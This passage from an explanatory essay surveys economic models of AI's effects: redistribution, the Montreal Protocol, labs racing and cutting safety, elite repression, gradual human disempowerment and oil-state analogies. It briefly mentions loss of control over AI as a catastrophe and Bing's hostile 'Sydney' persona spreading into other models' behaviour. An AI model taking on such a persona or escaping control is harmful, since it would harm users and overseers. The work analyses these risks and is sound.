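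The calculation is sensitive to how easily the government can tax the new income. Meltzer and Richard left capital out of their model, but automation would probably shift income towards people who own companies and machines, and they can move some of that income abroad. If taxation wasted twice as much after automation, the median voter would choose a rate of only 35% and end up with about 85. She would still gain from automation, but much less.

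The tax that voters choose also depends on who falls behind. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a society with three equal-sized groups earning 2, 3 and 7 has a mean income of 4 and a median of 3, so with the waste assumed above it votes for a 25% tax. If the groups earn 0, 4 and 8, inequality is higher, but the median voter earns the mean and votes for no tax. If AI impoverished only the bottom third, the majority might have no selfish reason to help them.

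The evidence for the theory is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratisation eventually raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16%, for example from 20% of GDP to 23%. But they found no robust effect on inequality. They suggest this may be because the rich keep control through lobbying and other means, or because the middle class votes the money to itself. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) notes that data often contradict the prediction that more unequal countries have larger governments. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* tested the model on American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support. The model also assumes that governments do what the median voter wants, which political scientists dispute. It therefore gives more reason to think that a majority would have a motive to share the gains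 from automation than to think that the majority would succeed.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of governments correcting a global externality. Manufacturers used cheap gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) explains that ultraviolet light breaks such gases apart high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys the ozone that protects people from skin cancer and cataracts. Neither the makers nor the users of CFCs paid for this damage.

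The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs two years later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

CFC manufacturers had opposed controls for about a decade. DuPont, the largest, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but these cost more than CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986, when regulation looked likely and substitutes feasible, DuPont backed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A company that switched alone would have lost sales to its rivals. A common rule removed this disadvantage and created a market for substitutes, in which DuPont could expect to do well.

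The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and rich countries later agreed to help cover poorer countries' costs. Every country eventually joined, which WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* calls rare for a treaty. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. IT-Online reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the recovery, because it also depends on the weather. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring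 of wind around Antarctica, enlarged it the next year. The 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of these substances as in 2000. Researchers expect the hole to close by the 2070s, more than 80 years after the treaty.

Governments also had to correct the treaty. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and according to WMO, a 2016 amendment commits countries to reduce them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines another weakness. The treaty exempts substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of them would escape into the air.

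AI resembles CFCs in some important ways. Its worst harms could cross borders, scientists are warning about them before there is proof, and a few large companies make the most capable systems. Some of those companies say they would accept a rule that bound their rivals too.

But AI differs greatly from CFCs. Refrigerators work about as well with another gas, while nobody has a safe substitute that is as capable as a frontier model. Inspectors can identify a CFC by its chemical formula, but they have no comparable test for whether a model is dangerous. A country that secretly made CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators, whereas one that secretly built a more powerful AI might gain a military advantage. Anyone can also download the parameters of an open-weight model and copy them without building a factory. A treaty on AI would therefore need much better verification and would have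 to work before the harm became irreversible.

### Why advanced capitalism and democracy may support each other

In the Montreal case, companies came to support a rule that governments were likely to impose anyway. The political scientist Torben Iversen and the economist David Soskice think business and democracy have a deeper common interest. In *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), they argue against the common view that companies able to move between countries can make governments compete for them until elections hardly matter.

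They argue that the most advanced companies depend on large numbers of educated people who work near one another, mostly in cities, and whose knowledge is hard to move. A company can threaten to leave, but it would lose much of that knowledge if it did. This gives governments more power over business than the usual account implies.

Skilled workers are also a large and politically active part of the electorate. They do well when advanced industries do well, so they reward parties that manage the economy competently. Many other voters hope that they or their children will join this group, and vote the same way. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for education and research, and to make companies compete even when they would prefer protection. These policies produce more advanced industry and more skilled voters, who support the same policies.

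Meltzer and Richard's median voter wants a share of other people's income, while Iversen and Soskice's wants an economy in which her own skills are valuable. She may even oppose generous benefits for the poor if she expects to pay for them.

The record of the rich democracies mostly fits this theory. Since the Second World War, nearly all of them have stayed both rich and democratic, through oil shocks, deindustrialisation and the arrival of the computer. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies as their economies advanced, although Singapore became rich without the same kind of competitive politics. This correlation cannot show which way the causation runs. The theory also explains the computer age better than it could explain an economy with little use for human skill, because its central mechanism works only while companies need many educated workers, and transformative AI might reduce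 that need.

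## How competition can reward risky deployment

Tsoy's travel agencies spend more on safety when they compete, because a safer chatbot wins customers. But competition can have the opposite effect when speed wins the market and most of the harm falls on other people. This is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety standard because its rivals may lower theirs. A small game with invented numbers shows when selfish but well-informed companies would lower their standards.

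### A race between two firms

Suppose two companies are competing to build a new AI system, and the winner will earn 100. Each can develop the system safely or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has a 75% chance of winning. Each company that goes fast adds 15 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, which would cost each company 50 and the public 500.

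If both are safe, each can expect 50. If only one goes fast, it can expect 75 − 0.15 × 50 = 67.5, and its rival can expect 25 − 0.15 × 50 = 17.5. If both go fast, each can expect 50 − 0.30 × 50 = 35.

| | Company A | Company B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A fast, B safe | 67.5 | 17.5 | −75 |
| Both fast | 35 | 35 | −150 |

Each company does better by going fast, whether its rival is safe (67.5 against 50) or fast (35 against 17.5). So both go fast and, like the hockey players, end up worse off than if both had been safe, with 35 each instead of 50.

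For each company, going fast raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth 25, but the added risk brings it an expected loss of 7.5. The total expected harm from that risk is 0.15 × 600 = 90, so the company bears only a twelfth of it.

A regulator could remove the incentive to go fast by charging each company for all the harm it risks by doing so. Going fast would then cost a company 90 and gain it only 25. Even a bit more than a quarter of the full charge would be enough. But the government would have to collect the money in advance, for instance through a tax or compulsory insurance, because a company could not pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

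The trap also disappears if speed matters less. If going fast raised a company's odds only from 50% to 55%, the company would gain 5 and lose 7.5, so both companies would choose safety without any regulation. With the danger unchanged, they will race only if going fast raises those odds above 57.5%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar game between two countries. Each can take fewer precautions to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

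### An early model

In the game, companies have equal abilities and only two options. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already studied a richer version in *Racing to the precipice*, where several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some number μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

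If μ is large, ability mostly decides who wins, but if it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who builds a working AI and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, the risk of disaster is higher by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

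s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving enmity reduces the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Doubling μ instead also removes the risk for two teams, because teams then gain too little by skimping on safety.

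More information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk if neither knows either team's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

The main weakness of this model is that each team chooses once, so it cannot respond to a rival cutting corners or slow down on condition that the others do. Abraham and colleagues also object that the model does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. More competition can also lower the risk in the model. If teams know only their own capability and ability matters a lot, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is a capable team that had no need to skimp on safety.

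### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the probability of doom but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

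Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even then. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm that stays out would also suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The worked game shows a similar pattern as more companies join. If three companies all go fast, each has an expected payoff of 33.3 − 0.45 × 50 = 10.8. With four, each has an expected payoff of 25 − 0.60 × 50 = −5, so all of them would be better off if the race had never started. But each stays in, because a company that quit would still face a 45% risk from the other three with no chance of the prize, an expected payoff of −22.5.

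Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues draw several policy conclusions from their model, though each holds only in some circumstances.

- Mergers can make the race safer, because fewer firms put less of their resources into speed.
- A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too.
- Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many.
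- A cautious government project can make private developers more careful.

Mergers would also weaken the competition that passes gains on to buyers, so what helps with safety could hurt prosperity.

The weakest assumption is that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Rinehart gives the example of companies that built alignment tools to release models sooner, which suggests that some safety work makes a company faster. The industry's total resources are not really fixed either, since investors can provide more money when a new firm enters.

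*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds races with negative value, using real options theory, a method for valuing the ability to wait. It describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy a dangerous technology even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. This is because, if a catastrophe would hit both players equally whoever deployed first, neither has a reason to let the other go first.

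In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, a large enough danger can stop a race between two states. Each state chooses between racing and pausing, and may consider ruin much worse than losing to its rival. Above a certain level of risk, pausing becomes its best response. Similarly, in the worked game, neither company would go fast if each lost more than about 167 in a catastrophe, instead of 50. A larger danger discourages a company only if its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

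### Releasing too early or too late

A company must also decide when to release a product it has built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now or spend one period testing it privately. The test never flags a safe product as dangerous, but it may miss a real danger. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market when the rival enters.

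For example, suppose the market is worth 100 in each period and there is a 10% chance that the products are unsafe. Either both are safe or neither is, and testing always finds the problem. An unsafe product would cost a firm serving the whole market 1,000. A firm that releases immediately and alone can expect to lose 10 in the first period, because 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If both firms wait, each can expect 45 in the second period and nobody gets hurt.

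But if the first mover keeps 75% of the market, a firm that releases early has a 90% chance of gaining an extra 25 later. That chance is worth 22.5, more than the loss of 10, so both firms release early. Each can then expect 40 instead of 45, and the public faces a danger that one more period of testing would have caught.

If the first mover keeps only 60%, the later gain is worth 9. A firm that expects its rival to wait will then wait too. If it expects its rival to release, its expected payoff is 40 from releasing and 36 from waiting, so it releases. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. In their general model, a race is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger and when the firms' products are more alike.

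Competition can also cause too much waiting. If private tests are poor and the products are similar, a rival's release is the best test available, so each firm would prefer that the other go first. The firms would earn more in total if both released at once, but only one or neither does. They race when the probability of danger is low, wait too long when it is higher, and are right to hold back when it is higher still.

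Early release is useful as an experiment mainly because a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. It is reasonable to assume this for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that someone has copied or that its owner can no longer control. The argument that firms wait too long to release products is therefore weakest for the worst dangers.

Choi and colleagues also find that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes can be too strict. A firm ignores the benefits that its customers get beyond what they pay, as well as harm to outsiders. If consumers gain C for each unit of profit and a catastrophe costs society D, the best liability for a firm without rivals is

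L = D/(1 + C)

If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm, because it keeps a fifth of the total benefit. If AI companies kept only 2.2% of the benefits, as Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, they should pay for 2.2% of the harm. Charging the firm for all of the harm was right in the worked game only because going fast brought consumers no benefit. When firms compete, even the right liability leaves the first-mover advantage in place, so Choi and colleagues think governments may also need to regulate releases directly.

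### Slowing down together

Companies can often see what their rivals are doing and change speed in response. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of ruin ends only when both have stopped. Another month of development is worthwhile for a firm if it raises the firm's future profits by a larger percentage, roughly, than that month's chance of ruin. If the risk is 2%, a firm would continue for a 3% gain, but for a 1% gain it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

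In this model, stopping is permanent, so the first firm to stop takes a large risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends before a certain point. But if they find out slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival is probably a fanatic that will never stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published a month later, models two firms that can pause and restart development. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research.

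Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow by an extra 5% a year (half of 20 − 10). A firm that keeps pace with safety research while its rival races gives up 10% a year in profit growth (half of 20). If the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance beyond the safe limit, the outcome depends on that risk as follows.

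| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

If safety research moved three quarters as fast as a racing firm, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%. Pacing is easier to sustain when it reduces growth less.

In a variant of the worked game, both companies staying safe and both going fast are stable outcomes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if one or both companies go fast, and going fast against a safe rival raises a company's chance of winning to 55%. Against a safe rival, going fast brings 55 − 15 = 40, which is less than the 50 from staying safe. Against a fast rival, going fast brings 35, while staying safe brings 45 − 15 = 30. Each company therefore does best by copying the other. Companies in this position do not need a regulator to force them to slow down, but each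 needs good evidence that the other is slowing down too.

This evidence may be hard to get, because frontier companies have more capable models internally than they have released. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay before rivals can see a firm's progress makes pacing impossible, because the firm can build a lead in secret. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20% a year, the formulas imply that pacing remains possible with a delay of up to about 17 months if the yearly risk is 6%, but only up to about eight months if it is 5.5%.

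Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. Anthropic's deletions from METR's report show why a company might be reluctant to do so.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model made a single choice after learning how close the competition was. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can use information to respond if a rival breaks the arrangement. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when companies can still change their decisions.

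The model's weakest assumption is that safety research advances at a fixed rate and that everybody knows how much capability it can make safe. No one can currently measure that limit for a frontier AI system, and a company that wants to go faster has an incentive to overestimate it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives dates and percentages for a race among three AI companies, or labs. The labs go through a takeoff that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use to make its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

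A longer takeoff gives safety research more time before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means more months spent with systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net risk that one more month of delay removes. He measures it in cumulative hazard, which adds up over time and can exceed 1. For example, a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75.

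A lab keeps slowing down until the value of a month falls to what the month costs it. For N racing labs, this cost is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the cost has three parts.

| Reason not to wait another month | One racing lab | All labs under a common rule |
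|---|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Other labs bear most of the loss from a catastrophe | 0.5% | 0 |
| A rival may win the prize | 7.5% | 0 |
| Total | about 8.3% | 0.25% |

Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, so a lab that speeds up bears only a third of the loss it risks causing the three labs. The third reason is that a lead raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. A common rule removes both reasons, because it delays all the labs together and one of them still wins the prize.

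| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If Gan removes the hazard externality but keeps the contest, the probability of catastrophe is 33%. Neither force alone would produce a risk close to that of the full race. If every lab raises its share of safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs also race harder, so the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would be about 4%.

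One lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow a firm that commits to caution. In Gan's model, if the prize is small compared with what the labs keep anyway, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

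However, if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would face all the danger its work added. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Instant copying weakens the incentive to invent, which is normally a problem but here makes the labs safer.

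In practice, labs would be much less open than this. Gan points out that they would publish late or keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The catastrophe in his model is also a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out criminals who might use the published findings.

Gan says that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be for labs to race this fast, and how much difference a common rule would make, but not that labs will race this fast.

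The gap is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less of the difference. If the starting probability is below about 12%, labs don't choose the 50% share, however strong the contest is. Gan notes that the median probability in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general forecast.

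The result also depends on the labs learning more about safety over time. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. Investors might not pay for computing power to grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months while almost none of it went into better AI models.

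The model also omits consumers' gains from AI. The common rule would delay the most advanced AI by more than four years, but the model counts this only as a delay to the labs' profits, discounted at 3% a year. If such AI could cure diseases, people would die waiting for it. On the other hand, the model omits all of the public's losses in a catastrophe, which is a reason to go slower. So 69 months is the best length for the labs in this scenario, but the best length for society could be much shorter or longer.

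### How much speed improves the odds

These models show that companies can create more danger than any of them wants, even if they fully understand the risk. But each model also has conditions under which companies hold back, usually because they would lose enough in a catastrophe or gain little from speed.

The conclusion depends most on how much speed raises the chance of winning. In the worked game, the companies race if going fast wins more than 57.5% of the time. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, lowering the first mover's market share from 75% to 60% lets both firms wait if each trusts the other to wait. Gan finds that halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while doubling the sensitivity raises the probability to 81%.

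Choi and colleagues list several good reasons to think that being early matters in AI. An early product collects user data that helps improve it. A lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. And customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits and fits into their work. But Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the data advantage can be weak, for example when rivals can obtain the same data or when more data soon stops helping.

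The models here don't measure whether going fast would raise a company's odds to 55% or 75%. Race experiments and the history of other industries are better evidence of what companies do, but the answer probably differs between markets. A company whose customers can switch to a better model next month has little to gain from releasing a dangerous one today. It would have far more to gain if being the first to build much more capable AI let it stay ahead permanently. Frontier companies may be in both kinds of competition at once, so careful behaviour with today's products would not guarantee careful behaviour later.

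## How AI could weaken workers and voters

Even if no company ever releases a dangerous system, AI could weaken the institutions that optimists expect to spread its benefits. Iversen and Soskice think rich democracies are stable partly because advanced companies need large numbers of educated workers. Several critics broadly agree, and think markets and elected governments served most people because firms needed workers and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. They worry that AI may end those needs.

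### Why elites gave up power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who would tax them, because they feared a revolution. The elite could have offered the poor higher benefits instead, but could also have taken them back once the unrest died down. The vote was much harder to take back, so it made the promise of continued benefits believable.

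Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the other 20% earn 300. The average income is 100. A democracy would tax everyone at 20% and pay everyone a grant of 20, leaving a poor person with 60 and a rich person with 260. A revolution would destroy 55% of the economy but give the rest to the poor, or about 56 each. The poor would therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to staying at 50.

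The elite could also pay the grant only in years when a revolution threatens. If one threatens in one year out of five, the poor can expect about 52 a year, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If one threatens in four years out of five, they can expect about 58, and the elite can stay in power. So a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote, because a constant threat makes the elite's promise to keep paying credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

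*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) adds another option to the model, which is for the elite to pay an army to prevent the revolution. In the example, democracy costs each rich person 40 a year, so the elite will accept democracy if the army would cost each of them more than 40, and repress the poor if it would cost less. Elites in very unequal societies are more likely to choose repression because they have more to lose from democracy.

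The British record fits the theory fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War contributed a lot to that increase.

But other explanations fit the timing too. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor. The more values mattered, the less reason there is to expect people to lose their rights when they lose bargaining power.

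### What AI changes in the bargain

Suppose automation doubles average income to 200, but a poor person's earnings fall to 10 and a rich person's rise to 960. With the same 20% tax, democracy now costs each rich person 152 a year instead of 40. An army that was much too expensive for the rich before may now seem worth paying for.

AI could also greatly reduce the number of soldiers and police needed for repression by automating surveillance and weapons. Repression has always required large numbers of them, and they want pay, may have relatives among the protesters and sometimes refuse to shoot. Strikes would lose their force if machines could keep production going without workers. If a revolution had no chance of success, the elite would not need to make concessions to prevent one.

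However, the rich could more easily afford to be generous. Bringing every poor person back up to 60 would cost each rich person 200, leaving them with 760, nearly three times their earlier income under democracy. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that each class cares only about its own income. That assumption is too cynical, but a society still loses something important when most of its citizens depend on the kindness of a few.

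Established democracies have already made the concession, but it may not last. In the 2001 model, elites overthrow a democracy when it taxes them heavily and a coup would destroy little income. Coups are therefore more likely in recessions, when there is less income to lose. If an automated economy could keep running through a political crisis, a coup would destroy less income in good years too, so elites would have less reason to avoid one.

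### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of society without anyone planning to take it from them. They distinguish between deliberate control, such as voting or boycotting a company, and the influence people have because society can't function without them. They think people's control depends more on this influence, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

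Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to make it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so more firms hand decisions to AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version of the scenario, people live comfortably on benefits or investments but have little say in where the economy goes. In the harsher one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy.

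Culture, which here includes beliefs and habits as well as art, has also depended on people. A community that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to fail, and the ideology dies out with it. This limit on harmful ideas would be weaker if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example, Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, these became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality with little prompting. The example is weak, since Sydney spread mainly because people found it fascinating.

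Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as soldiers and police, and any of them can refuse. If AI replaced them, elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law was. Protests would have less effect on a government that could predict them and no longer needed the protesters' cooperation.

The argument is strongest on why these systems may fail to correct each other. If the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everybody an income, citizens would come to depend on it for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have power over what they hear about the government. Each remedy relies more on an institution that AI is also weakening. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete,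 plausible plan for stopping the process.

The case that AI could shrink human influence is stronger than the case that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. It defines people who survive as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

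Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario assumes feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People often react to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it will fail. Jedlička suspects that expecting advanced AI may cause the most consequential disruption, before the technology arrives. The objection is good, but it gives more reason to expect conflict than a happy ending. It also suggests that resistance would be most effective early, while a strike can still stop production.

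### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need their people less than most do because their money comes from oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them to predict how AI will affect politics. A government that taxes its people earns more when they are productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A government funded by oil needs only enough people to extract it. The paper predicts that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies will be in a similar position, and investing in people will no longer pay.

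Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the claim that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but those teachers' jobs also depend on someone paying for the school.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The United States is far from that. Income and payroll taxes brought in 84% of federal revenue in 2023, according to Butterick. But relying on these taxes means mass unemployment would cut revenue sharply just when more people needed benefits.

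But not all oil states neglect their people. The Intelligence Curse compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had oil and gas income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Early childhood deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, oversimplifies the analogy by listing Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

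The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to share. Their explanation is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Drago and Laine reply that AI would let rulers spot and crush a revolt, so the threat would no longer give them a reason to share.

Political scientists have also argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy at all. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, pay for patronage and afford more repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in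 some cases back to the nineteenth century, and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. In general they didn't, and some of the results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, which gave rulers sole control of the money. If this is right, the danger depends more on who controls the revenue than on the resource itself. AI profits that stay with private companies look more like oil profits before nationalisation, though private owners could use them to buy political influence.

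There is also stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example of such a democracy. Venezuela fits this pattern less well, as Butterick points out, because it was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s.

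A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo, two of the examples in *The Intelligence Curse*, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The commenter also thought the scenario works only if AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous.

The oil evidence gives only modest support for the prediction that AI will undermine today's democracies. But it may understate the problem, because even the richest oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, and nobody has observed a government that doesn't.

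### When machines favoured ordinary workers

Technology has weakened workers before and later strengthened them. Boix, in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* (2019), divides the history of capitalism into three stages, named after Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley. The factories of nineteenth-century Manchester replaced skilled craftsmen with cheap unskilled labour, and many people on both sides thought that capitalism could not survive universal suffrage. Detroit's assembly lines made workers with little schooling productive enough to earn good wages. Most voters then had a stake in the system, and parties of the left and right could agree on markets and elections. Computers have since replaced many of these middle-wage jobs and raised the pay of highly educated people.

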